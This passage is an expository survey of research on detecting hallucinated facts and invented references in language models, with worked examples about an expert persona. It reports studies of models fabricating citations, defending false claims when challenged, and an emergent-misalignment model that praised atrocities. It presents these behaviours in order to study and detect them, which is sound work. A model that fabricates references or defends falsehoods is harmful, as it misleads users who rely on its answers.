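Asking the same questions under every prompt makes a modest study much more sensitive. Imagine 300 questions, with 36 invented references under the neutral prompt and 51 under the expert one. That is a rise from 12% to 17%. If the researchers had used different questions for each prompt, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point difference would run from about −0.6 to 10.6 points, which includes no effect at all. With the same questions, they can count the changes. Suppose that the expert persona produces a new invention on 25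 questions and removes one on 10. The standard error of the difference is then

√(25 + 10 − 15²/300) ÷ 300 ≈ 0.0195

or about 2 points. The interval narrows to between 1.2 and 8.8 points, and the effect is now distinguishable from chance.

The same conversations could include a question about the speaker's own training. If the answers include a university under the cardiologist persona but not under the neutral prompt, the persona has caused the model to invent a detail, and the researchers would not need a database to prove it.

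## Measurements inside the network

Experiments on a model's answers can show that a persona makes it say more false things, but not whether the network encodes those things as false while the model speaks in character. Researchers can look for this directly if they have access to the network's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They can also look for a sign that the network lacks a fact, which matters more for invented references.

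### How a truth probe works

A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input and scores a statement as true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained probes for networks in the LLaMA-2 family on short statements of a fixed form, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". They ran each statement through the network and recorded the activation x at the end of the sentence. The simplest of their probes then subtracts one average from another:

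θ = (average activation for true statements) − (average activation for false statements)

A new statement's score is the dot product θ · x, where x is its activation. The logistic function turns this score into a number between 0 and 1. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but suppose there were only two, both measured from the average over all statements. If true statements average (1, −0.5) and false ones average (−1, 0.5), then θ, the first average minus the second, is (2, −1). A new statement with the activation (0.8, 0.2) scores 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.4, which becomes 0.80, so the probe labels it true.

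The researchers chose to measure activations at the end of the sentence because of an experiment. They asked the network to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE, and replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto. Replacing the activations at a small group of positions, including the end of the statement, pushed the answer towards TRUE.

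A probe picks up whatever separates the two groups in its training data, which may not be truth. Among the statements about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the text, so a probe trained on them could be measuring only plausibility. When "not" is added, the correlation is −0.63, because the network gives France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". Some earlier probes did fail on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark therefore trained on statements together with their negations. They also built a set of 10,000 nonfactual texts that end in either a likely or an unlikely token, to check whether a probe was only detecting likely text.

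"The Geometry of Truth" reports that larger networks encode truth in a more general way. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in the opposite direction from those of the form "x is smaller than y", while in the 70B version both separated in the same direction. But the main statements tested were simple ones that the network very probably encodes, and it is unclear what a probe trained on them measures when a statement concerns a study that never existed.

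### Speaking as Darwin

Sturgeon and colleagues used truth probes to test whether a network that speaks as Charles Darwin also starts to encode Darwin's mistakes as true. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical people, such as Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They repeated the main tests on the much smaller Qwen 3 8B.

For each character, a Claude model wrote 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. It wrote another 120 false statements, on matching topics, that the character would have rejected. Since all 240 are false, a difference between the two sets should come from the character.

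Sturgeon and colleagues changed the network in five ways:

- *System prompt*: a description of the character's identity, era, manner and limits of knowledge.
- *Biographical examples*: up to 32 questions and first-person answers that suggest the character without naming it.
- *Persona fine-tuning*: further training on 300 answers written in character.
- *Character training*: a longer process that trains the network to follow a written account of the character's outlook, and then on its own self-descriptions in that role.
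- *Emergent misalignment*: training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, after which a network behaves badly on many unrelated subjects. This network did not play a historical character and served as a comparison.

With the system prompt, the model answered questions about its name, birthplace, era and similar details in character 100% of the time. Persona fine-tuning reached 98.4%. Using 32 biographical examples reached only 50.4%, with near-complete success for some famous characters and none for some obscure ones.

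The researchers trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements from the collection by Marks and Tegmark. To compare networks, they put its scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) ÷ (average for true statements − average for false statements)

The rescaled score is 0 for the average false statement and 1 for the average true one. If false statements average −2 and true ones average 3 before rescaling, a score of −1 becomes 0.2.

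They also ran two behavioural tests. In the challenge test, they wrote the false claim into the model's own turn and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model then judged whether the first model stood by the claim. In the second test, they asked the model a new question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether it used the claim in its reasoning. The table gives the results for Llama.

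| Change to the network | Rise in calibrated score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning hardly changed the probe score, and the model usually backed down when challenged, often while staying in character. It still defended 64.9% of the true statements that the character would have accepted, so it wasn't giving in to every challenge. Character training made the model defend its false beliefs about as often as emergent misalignment did, with a smaller change in the probe score. The misaligned Llama had the largest shift in probe score of the three, although it gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions.

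The rows are not strictly comparable. The first two concern a historical character's false beliefs. The +0.28 comes from statements that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible. The behavioural tests of that network used 390 statements in 13 categories. The figure for character training is the rise relative to matched falsehoods that the character would reject. It was larger in a deeper layer, at +0.201.

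### The protected beliefs

The simplest reading is that the character changes what the model says while the network still encodes the modern facts, but one result complicates this. A system prompt lowered the raw probe scores of all kinds of statements, including true ones, probably because the chat format shifts the scores. In one of Llama's middle layers, however, scores fell by 1.88 for falsehoods the character would have rejected and by only 0.91 for falsehoods the character would have believed.

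Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference, here 0.97, a protection gap. In a deeper layer, where the probe worked better on chat-formatted text, the gap was 0.86 with the system prompt, 0.93 with persona fine-tuning, 0.46 with 32 biographical examples and 0.56 with character training. The gap with the system prompt was positive for all 15 characters.

These gaps are in raw units and look much smaller on the calibrated scale from 0 to 1. After persona fine-tuning, the false beliefs scored 0.43 on that scale, compared with 0.86 for true statements that the character would have accepted. When the researchers retrained the probe on the fine-tuned Llama and compared the two sets of falsehoods on the calibrated scale, the gap disappeared (−0.029). The protection appeared for every character under a system prompt, but its size depends on the probe.

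The false beliefs also seem to have started well above 0, at about 0.38, since fine-tuning raised them by 0.05, to 0.43. The idea of an aether appears in many old books and sounds far more sensible than the claim that Chicago is in Canada, so the probe's scores may partly reflect plausibility. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

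In a control experiment, biographical examples that matched the character gave a gap of 0.88 in the middle layer of Llama. Examples from other characters gave 0.67, and neutral facts about subjects such as Antarctica gave 0.33. So a good part of the effect in Llama came from having example text in the prompt, whether or not it matched the character. In Qwen, only the matching examples produced a positive gap.

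Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate falsehoods that a character would believe from those the character would reject. It was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's (a cosine similarity of −0.003, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 identical). The network therefore encodes what the character would endorse separately from what is true. This makes it less likely that the truth probe simply measures what Darwin would say, though a prompt could still affect both.

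The link between probe score and behaviour was positive but weak. The model defended about 7% of the statements that scored one standard deviation below the mean, and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above it. The score is a poor predictor of whether the model would defend any single claim.

The most relevant result for expert personas is that a system prompt can change a model's voice completely while barely changing what its network encodes as true. That supports the role-play account, at least for facts the network has stored. All of Darwin's false beliefs contradict something Llama very probably encodes. But when the professor of cardiology cites Harlan and Voss, the network may hold no fact about who published in that journal in 2014, and a probe could then detect only how plausible the reference sounds.

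### Names the network recognises

For studying invention, it is more useful to measure whether the network has an internal signal that it lacks a fact. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Google's Gemma 2 networks. They asked the networks for details of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the network got at least two details right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

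They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the activations, and many of them correspond to something a person can name. For every feature, they calculated a separation score:

separation = (share of unknown entities on which it is active) − (share of known entities on which it is active)

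A feature that is active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two rates. The researchers kept the feature whose lowest score across the four kinds of entity was highest, so that it would not be specific to one kind, such as films. They chose a feature for known entities the same way. The unknown-entity feature is active on the misspelled name "Michael Joordan", the made-up film *20 Angry Men* and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

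The researchers tested whether changing the strength of the features affects what the model says. They put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Without any changes, the model declined some of them. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, it declined almost all of them, and when they removed that feature's direction from the network, it declined far fewer. Strengthening the feature also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist.

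Part of the mechanism seems to involve attention heads that copy facts about an entity from its name to the place where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the name. But the added vectors were about twice as large as the activations, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

These features were part of the network before post-training, and they influence whether the chat version abstains. Kalai and colleagues suggested that post-training teaches a model when to say "I don't know". This result suggests that it does so partly by connecting these existing features to refusal.

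A model's replies do not always reflect this signal. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. They also searched for a feature that predicts wrong answers when the model does not decline to answer. The best feature, in the chat model Gemma 2B, had an AUROC of 0.732. This feature is active on phrases such as "remains under investigation", which suggests it responds to missing information in general. Its AUROC is about the same as in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, where removing most of the errors meant withholding half of the right answers.

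### A real paper with the wrong author

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a copy of the network from interpretable features, traced which features influenced a given answer, and tested the result by suppressing or strengthening those features in the original network.

Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays. The model did not recognise the name, and it apologised and replied that it could find no record of him. Tracing its internal activity revealed a group of "can't answer" features that ordinary chat prompts seem to activate by default. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppressed the "can't answer" features and the model answered "basketball". When the researchers strengthened the known-entity features for the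 Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess.

The model could give a false citation when it recognised a researcher's name but did not know the person's papers. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, it said it could not name one with confidence. In the Karpathy case, several known-entity features were weakly active, probably because the network recognised his name. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer.

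Recognising a name can switch off a network's tendency to abstain even when the network has not stored what that person wrote, which would explain why invented references so often contain the names of real, prominent scholars. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know? (2026)* studies the same distinction between familiarity with an entity and the reliability of answers about it, using athletes, cities, writers and musicians in four Polish-language networks.

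The evidence for the mechanism is limited to a few worked cases. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose successful cases to present. They needed strong interventions to change the answers. Strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan, so they have found only part of the mechanism.

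The default refusal also seems to be part of the assistant character. Without the chat format, Haiku completed the sentence about Michael Batkin with "pickleball". An expert persona keeps the chat format but changes the character, which might weaken the default refusal or suppress it by making a subject seem familiar. Neither study tested an expert persona. Researchers could test one by measuring the "can't answer" features on the same unanswerable question under a professor prompt and a neutral one.

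"Persona Vectors" (2025) describes another possible measurement. It takes a network's average activations under system prompts that encourage making things up and subtracts the average under prompts that discourage it. The result is a direction for hallucination, and moving the activations along it makes invented answers more or less common. This direction measures the model's tendency to invent, not whether it lacks a particular fact. If a professor prompt moved the activations toward hallucination before the model began its answer, that would be evidence that the persona encourages invention.

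### Stored answers that do not come out

A network can also fail to produce a fact that it has stored. Gekhman and colleagues measured this hidden knowledge with questions whose answers are hard to guess, about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives three scores for six candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B. The second score is the probability that the network answers "True" when asked whether the candidate is correct, and the third comes from a probe.

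| Candidate | Probability of generating it | Rated "True" by the network | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

With two correct candidates and four wrong ones, there are eight pairs to compare. The probability of generating an answer ranks the correct one higher in three pairs, the network's own rating does so in five, and the probe does so in all eight. But the probe scores every answer below 0.5, so with the usual threshold of 0.5 for labeling answers true or false, it would reject both correct ones.

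A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones across many questions may only be detecting uncertainty. A network can encode that its answer is doubtful without encoding the right one. Gekhman and colleagues reduced this problem by ranking many answers to the same question. They also trained the probe mostly on questions the network could answer, so that it would learn to recognise correct answers and not just easy questions.

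The hidden knowledge was hard to use. Across the three networks, greedy decoding answered 21.2% of questions correctly. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer wherever sampling had missed it, the probe's choice was right for 32.0% of questions. Most of the possible gain was therefore not achieved, because the networks did not generate the answers that the probe would have chosen.

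An expert persona that adds no facts to a prompt could still make a network more likely to generate a fact it has stored, although the role-play account might seem to rule this out. Gekhman and colleagues used a single wording for each question, so they did not test whether another prompt would do better, and they studied only networks with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

A probe could also check the professor's answers while the model writes them. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation (2025)* describes probes that label each named entity in a long answer as supported or hallucinated, so they are well suited to checking the names and titles in a reference. The researchers tested the probes on 2,000 prompts for long answers and on medical questions from a collection not used in training.

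Anyone using such a probe to compare personas would have to check whether the prompt itself changes the probe's scores. Sturgeon and colleagues' probe, trained on plain text, had an AUROC of 0.92 on chat-formatted statements in a deep layer of Llama, but did no better than chance in some middle layers. Their system prompts also lowered the scores of both true and false statements. If the threshold were set under a neutral prompt, this shift would make the probe flag more of the professor's statements as false, even if the statements were identical under both prompts.

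## Checks that ask the same model again

A user of a commercial chatbot cannot inspect the network's activations, but can ask the same question again and see whether the answers differ. Researchers have built several detection methods on this idea. Some repeat the question, some reword it, and some ask about a different part of the answer. The main studies did not use expert personas, so applying their results to the professor of cardiology is partly inference.

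### Comparing a passage with fresh samples

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, check a passage one sentence at a time:

1. The model answers a request at temperature 0. This is the passage to check.
2. It answers the same request 20 more times at temperature 1.
3. For every sentence in the passage and every sample, a second prompt asks whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5.
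4. The average over the 20 samples is the sentence's score.

If only 3 of the 20 samples support the sentence "Harlan and Voss found a fall of 11%", it scores 17/20, or 0.85.

To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people with long Wikipedia articles. They labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand and found errors in 73% of them. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average share of flagged sentences that contain errors as the detector flags more sentences. A detector that flagged sentences at random would score 73 out of 100, so these figures are not comparable with AUROC. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4, and the best measure based on the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to its own words scored 87.5.

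The method was worse at identifying sentences without errors, where it scored 67.1 against 27.0 for chance. But it ranked whole passages well. Its scores correlated with the human labels at 0.78, compared with 0.86 when the researchers replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article.

Passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one against 20 extra samples takes 160 comparisons. Using four samples takes a fifth of the computation, and the correlation was still 0.76. A version that needs much less computation skips the second prompt and finds the word in each sentence that occurs least often in the samples. If "Voss" appears in the professor's answer but in none of the others, that alone is reason for suspicion. This version scored 85.6, not far below the score from GPT-3's own probabilities.

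### Semantic entropy

Counting words can make two answers look different when they mean the same thing, so Farquhar and colleagues group the answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Suppose a user asks ten times, each time in a new conversation, who wrote the 2014 study in *Annals of Ambulatory Cardiology* on walking and blood pressure. A second model compares the answers in pairs. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question, so "Harlan and Voss" and "The authors were Harlan and Voss" go together. An answer that matches no existing group starts a new one.

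The semantic entropy is then

SE = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of the answers in each group, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose the ten answers fall into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

| Authors named | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlan and Voss | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| Harlan and Lindqvist | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| Petrov and Voss | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| Okafor | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |

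The total is about 1.28 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different answers would give ln 10, or about 2.30. The score applies to the question, not to any one answer. It shows that the model has no settled answer, but not whether any of the four groups of answers is right.

This is the discrete version, which needs only the text of the answers. The standard version weights each answer by the probability the network gave it and performed about the same.

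Farquhar and colleagues tested the standard version on six open models and five sets of questions, covering trivia, life sciences, Google searches, Wikipedia facts and school mathematics. They sampled ten answers per question. The method's AUROC for predicting wrong answers averaged 0.790 over the 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping step and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The method's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. It cannot detect mistakes that a model learned from its training data and makes every time. The wrong answers included such mistakes, so the method probably does better than 0.790 on confabulations alone.

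The result depends on how the program groups the answers. When Llama 2 gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the program put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer. In another case it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same, although the question was which of them a disease inflames. Author lists often contain such near matches. If the program separated "Harlan and Voss" from "Harlan, Voss and others", splitting the group of four into two pairs, the entropy would rise from 1.28 to 1.56 with no change in the model. Programs also use different models to judge entailment, as *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, notes about its own version.

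Farquhar and colleagues say in the accompanying blog post that about five samples are plenty, and that the method takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) points to a substitute that takes less computation, the "semantic entropy probes" that Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, but these probes need access to the model's activations.

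### Long answers and repeated references

A long answer contains many claims, and new samples may cover other topics. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each text into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. Each claim's score was the entropy of those answers and the original claim, averaged over the questions. On 150 claims about 21 little-known people, these scores identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

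The professor's reply would become questions about the authors, journal, year and percentage. The answers are not independent, because once "Harlan and Voss" is in the text, the network predicts the next words from it and may produce the same year every time.

Chakrabarti (2026, *Reliability Scales Inversely*) found a pattern of this kind in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. He checked the claims in their long answers by web search and compared the first false claim in each run with the false claims directly after it. The later claims were nearly four times as numerous, and their semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower, with the average falling from 0.255 to 0.167 in the 8B model. A claim was also more likely to be false if the previous one was, by a factor that rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the largest, although larger models made fewer errors overall. The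 study is a preprint by one author at a small company. Its averages cover only false claims, so they do not show how many true claims would score below 0.167, and the loss in detection could be smaller or larger than the fall in entropy.

If the result holds for references, resampling should work best on the first invented detail, so a user checking the professor's citation should ask about the authors or the title before supplying any other part of it.

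Repeating the same prompt also helps with recent commercial models. Naser gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2.5, the same citation prompts three times. References that appeared in at least two of the three runs were real 88.9% of the time, compared with 58.3% of all references. As with Naser's comparison between models, the 88.9% figure may be too high if it includes the prompts that supplied a list of real papers. About one in nine of the repeated references could not be matched to an index, so a user who trusts any reference that appears twice will still accept some false ones.

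### Rewording the question

A model may keep giving the same wrong answer to one wording of a question but answer another wording correctly. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 "Is 3691 a prime number?" and it repeatedly said no, giving 7 and 13 as factors in one answer and 7 and 19 in another. When they asked "Is the number 3691 prime?", it correctly said yes.

SAC3 has the model write ten questions with the same meaning as the original and discard any that turn out to differ. The model answers each one once. Another prompt compares every new question and answer, taken together, with the original pair. It has to compare pairs because "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "no" to "Does 3691 have other factors?" The score is the share of pairs that disagree with the original. A second model can answer the original and reworded questions too, and its disagreements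 add to the score:

total = rewording score + λ × (second model's score on the original question + second model's score on the rewordings)

The weight λ is 1 by default, and a user who trusts the second model less can lower it.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with ten samples of the original question, using GPT-3.5 as the model under test. The table gives the AUROC.

| Method | Prime numbers | US senators | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
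|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, ten samples | 0.659 | 0.561 | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Ten rewordings | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Rewordings answered by a second model | not given | not given | 0.880 | 0.727 |

The near-perfect scores in the first two columns are weak evidence. Every number in the first set was prime, and the researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves ("No, it is not a prime number"). A model that said yes to any reworded question about primes would have separated the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly without testing any number. The senator questions, which asked whether a state had ever had a senator from a certain college, have the same flaw because the right answer was always no.

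The other two sets used wrong answers from GPT-3.5 that people had labelled. Rewording added about 7 points in both and also helped with GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. The gains shrank after about five rewordings, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that two to four are enough in practice.

The second model, Guanaco-33B, helped on HotpotQA but scored lower than the rewordings alone on Natural Questions. On another version of the senator test, which contained only wrong answers, it did far worse than GPT-3.5 because it refused to answer many questions. The way a checking method counts refusals therefore affects its results. If a neutral prompt produces "I don't know" where the professor persona produced a citation, a program could record a disagreement, an agreement or nothing.

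### Asking who wrote the paper

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, compared two follow-up questions about a paper a model has cited, whether it exists and who wrote it. They took the idea from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask what a suspect was holding instead of whether it was a gun. Two people who invent a story can easily both say yes, but they are less likely to invent the same description.

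In one study, six models, including GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, each suggested 1,000 titles on computer science topics. A title counted as real if a Bing search for the exact words found it. Four experts checked 100 of the results and agreed with at least 99. By this test, GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles and Llama 2 13B, the worst model, 76.7%.

For the direct question, each model answered ten times whether the paper existed, and the score was the share of yes answers. For the indirect question, it listed the paper's authors in three separate conversations and then rated the overlap between the lists from 0 to 100, and the score was the average rating. In the running example, where the ten answers fell into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1, 10 of the 45 possible pairs match, so the average overlap would be 22% if partial matches counted as zero.

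With GPT-4, the best direct question (AUROC 0.887) and the indirect question (0.878) worked about equally well. The indirect question worked better with ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B. Combining the two gave the best results for every model, but no method worked well for the smallest, Llama 2 7B.

In the most common failures of the direct question, the model says yes to an invented title that sounds plausible, as it often does for a survey of a well-known topic. The indirect question most commonly fails when a title suggests an obvious author. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and in all three conversations attributed it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. An invented cardiology paper might pass in the same way if its title resembled a famous cardiologist's work.

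The indirect question can also cause a real paper to be rejected if the network has not stored its authors. In Niimi's audit, GPT-4.1 named first authors correctly for papers with far fewer citations than those for which it named co-authors correctly. Asking only for the first author should therefore raise fewer false alarms, although nobody in either study tried it.

Evaluating every method on GPT-4's 1,000 titles cost about $74 at 2023 prices, or 7 cents a title. Agrawal and colleagues called their methods impractically expensive and pointed out that looking a paper up in an index is more accurate. They tested the methods to find out whether a network encodes anything that separates its real references from its invented ones. GPT-4 evidently does, since asking it further questions separated the two fairly well. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that part of the problem lies in how a model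 generates text, not in what it learned.

### Removing the professor

If rewording a question can expose an error, changing the persona should be able to as well. A user could ask for the study with the professor prompt, with a neutral prompt and with another character, such as a gardener. If a reference appears only with the professor prompt, the model probably never stored it. This is an inference, because neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues varied the persona, although Farquhar and colleagues suggest extending their method to rephrased questions and counterfactual scenarios.

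The most relevant test changes how confident the model sounds. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) compares a model's ordinary answer with one that has to begin with a hedge such as "I am not sure but it could be". A changed answer suggests that the model had no stored fact to rely on. The method needs only a few answers, compared with about ten for earlier methods, but adding a hedge does not remove a claim of expertise.

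*PICon* (2026) interviews simulated people over many turns, checks whether their statements contradict each other or known facts, and repeats some questions to see whether the answers stay the same. It tested eight such agents alongside 63 real people, and none of the agents did well on all three checks. But the repeated questions only test consistency, so a simulated professor who always claimed the same invented degree would pass them.

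The case for removing the professor is strongest when the persona itself makes the answer stable. Imagine that the professor names Harlan and Voss in ten out of ten samples, while the neutral prompt gives "I know of no such study" ten times. Resampling under either prompt gives an entropy of 0 and no warning. To measure the effect of the prompt, pool the answers and subtract the average entropy within each prompt:

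persona effect = SE(all 20 answers) − average of SE(professor) and SE(neutral)

The 20 answers form two groups of ten, so their pooled entropy is ln 2, or 0.69. The average entropy of the two prompts is 0, so the persona effect is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69. If instead both prompts produced the same groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1 answers, the pooled entropy and the average would both be 1.28 and the effect would be zero. The network's answers would still vary, but the professor persona would not be the cause.

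A detail that disappears with the professor is not certain to be false. The professor prompt might bring out a study that the network has stored but seldom produces, as in the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues measured. Suppose that half of the professor's references are invented and that the neutral prompt fails to reproduce 80% of the invented ones and 10% of the stored ones. Then the chance that a missing reference is invented is

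0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.89

If the neutral prompt also misses 40% of the stored references, because they are obscure, the chance falls to 0.67. These percentages are hypothetical. Researchers could measure the real ones by running the check on references they had already looked up.

A reference may still be invented even if the model repeats it under every persona. The title that GPT-4 attributed to Hillier and Lieberman would lead the model to name them as readily when it plays a gardener as when it plays a professor.

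### Errors that the model repeats

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how often models repeat an error and how well detectors catch repeated errors. They compared a model's greedy answer with 15 samples at temperature 0.5, and called a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They then tested each detector on two sets with equal numbers of errors, where the errors in one set all varied between samples and those in the other were all self-consistent. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA.

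| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.846 | 0.624 |
| The model's own rating of its answer | 0.802 | 0.684 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.923 | 0.522 |
| Probe on the model's activations | 0.899 | 0.740 |

Semantic entropy was the best detector of varying errors and little better than chance on repeated ones. This follows almost directly from the definition, since an answer that never changes has no entropy. It can even do worse than chance, because a right answer that varies slightly looks more suspicious than a wrong one that never varies. With Mistral-12B on a set of science questions the AUROC was 0.363. More surprisingly, the probe also lost much of its accuracy, although it reads the activations and does not depend on repetition. (Tan and colleagues had trained it on a different set of questions, but a probe trained on TriviaQA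 itself also fell from 0.927 to 0.792.)

The two columns may help explain the average AUROC of 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues found. If a third of all errors were self-consistent, semantic entropy's overall AUROC would be about 0.923 × 2/3 + 0.522 × 1/3 = 0.79. The match isn't proof, because the models and questions were different, but it shows how a method that is excellent at detecting one kind of error can look mediocre when all errors are counted together.

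The low temperature makes repetition more likely. Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.1 to a single alternative. At temperature 1, the chance that 15 samples all repeat the wrong answer is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%. At temperature 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.988, and the chance of 15 repeats rises to about 83%. Some of the errors that Tan and colleagues call self-consistent would therefore vary at temperature 1, which Farquhar and colleagues used. A user who can set the temperature should raise it before resampling.

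Larger models do not solve the problem. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Resampling should therefore catch a smaller share of the errors that larger models make. Farquhar and colleagues saw no such decline between 7 and 70 billion parameters, but they tested older models, and neither study includes a model from 2026.

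Other detectors besides semantic entropy show the same pattern. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) compared the average scores of several detectors and found a larger difference between answers that changed with the prompt and answers that did not than between right and wrong answers. These detectors measure whether an answer is stable, which is useful evidence about its truth only if most false answers are unstable. The high-certainty errors that Simhi and colleagues found on facts the model had stored are another exception.

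### Taking a reading from a second network

Different models usually don't share self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. On the rest, Llama may have been right, wrong in another way or inconsistent, any of which could help a checker spot Qwen's error. Invented references seem to vary in a similar way. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, models that fabricated a reference rarely reproduced any part of the fabrications already circulating in published papers.

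Tan and colleagues use this in a *cross-model probe*. They feed the question and the first model's answer into a second network, the verifier, and record its activations at the last token. They train one probe on these activations and another on the first model's own, and combine the two scores:

score = (1 − λ) × (score from the first model) + λ × (score from the verifier)

The setting for λ is chosen by testing values between 0 and 1 on separate questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, adding Qwen2.5-14B as the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.740 to 0.802.

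The size of the improvement from adding a verifier depends on the model used. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions, a probe on the model itself scored 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama as the verifier raised this to 0.845, and using Llama-3.1-70B instead raised it to 0.879. With the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the best λ was 1, so the combined score used none of the first model's activations. The large verifiers probably help mainly because they have stored more of the answers.

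That limits how well the method can check the professor's reply. Both networks may lack information about an obscure cardiology study, and the verifier's activations might then reflect only how plausible the names sound. Training a probe also requires questions with known answers, and outside users cannot train one on a commercial model whose activations are private. They could, however, train a probe on an open network alone and run the professor's reply through that network.

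### The price of abstaining

A developer could have the professor abstain when the ten answers differ too much, but would have to choose a threshold. The confidence scores of right and wrong answers overlap, so a stricter threshold removes more errors but also withholds more right answers, as in the simulation by Yona and colleagues. Semantic entropy's average AUROC of 0.790 falls in the range where, in that simulation, removing most of the errors meant withholding between 28% and 52% of the right answers.

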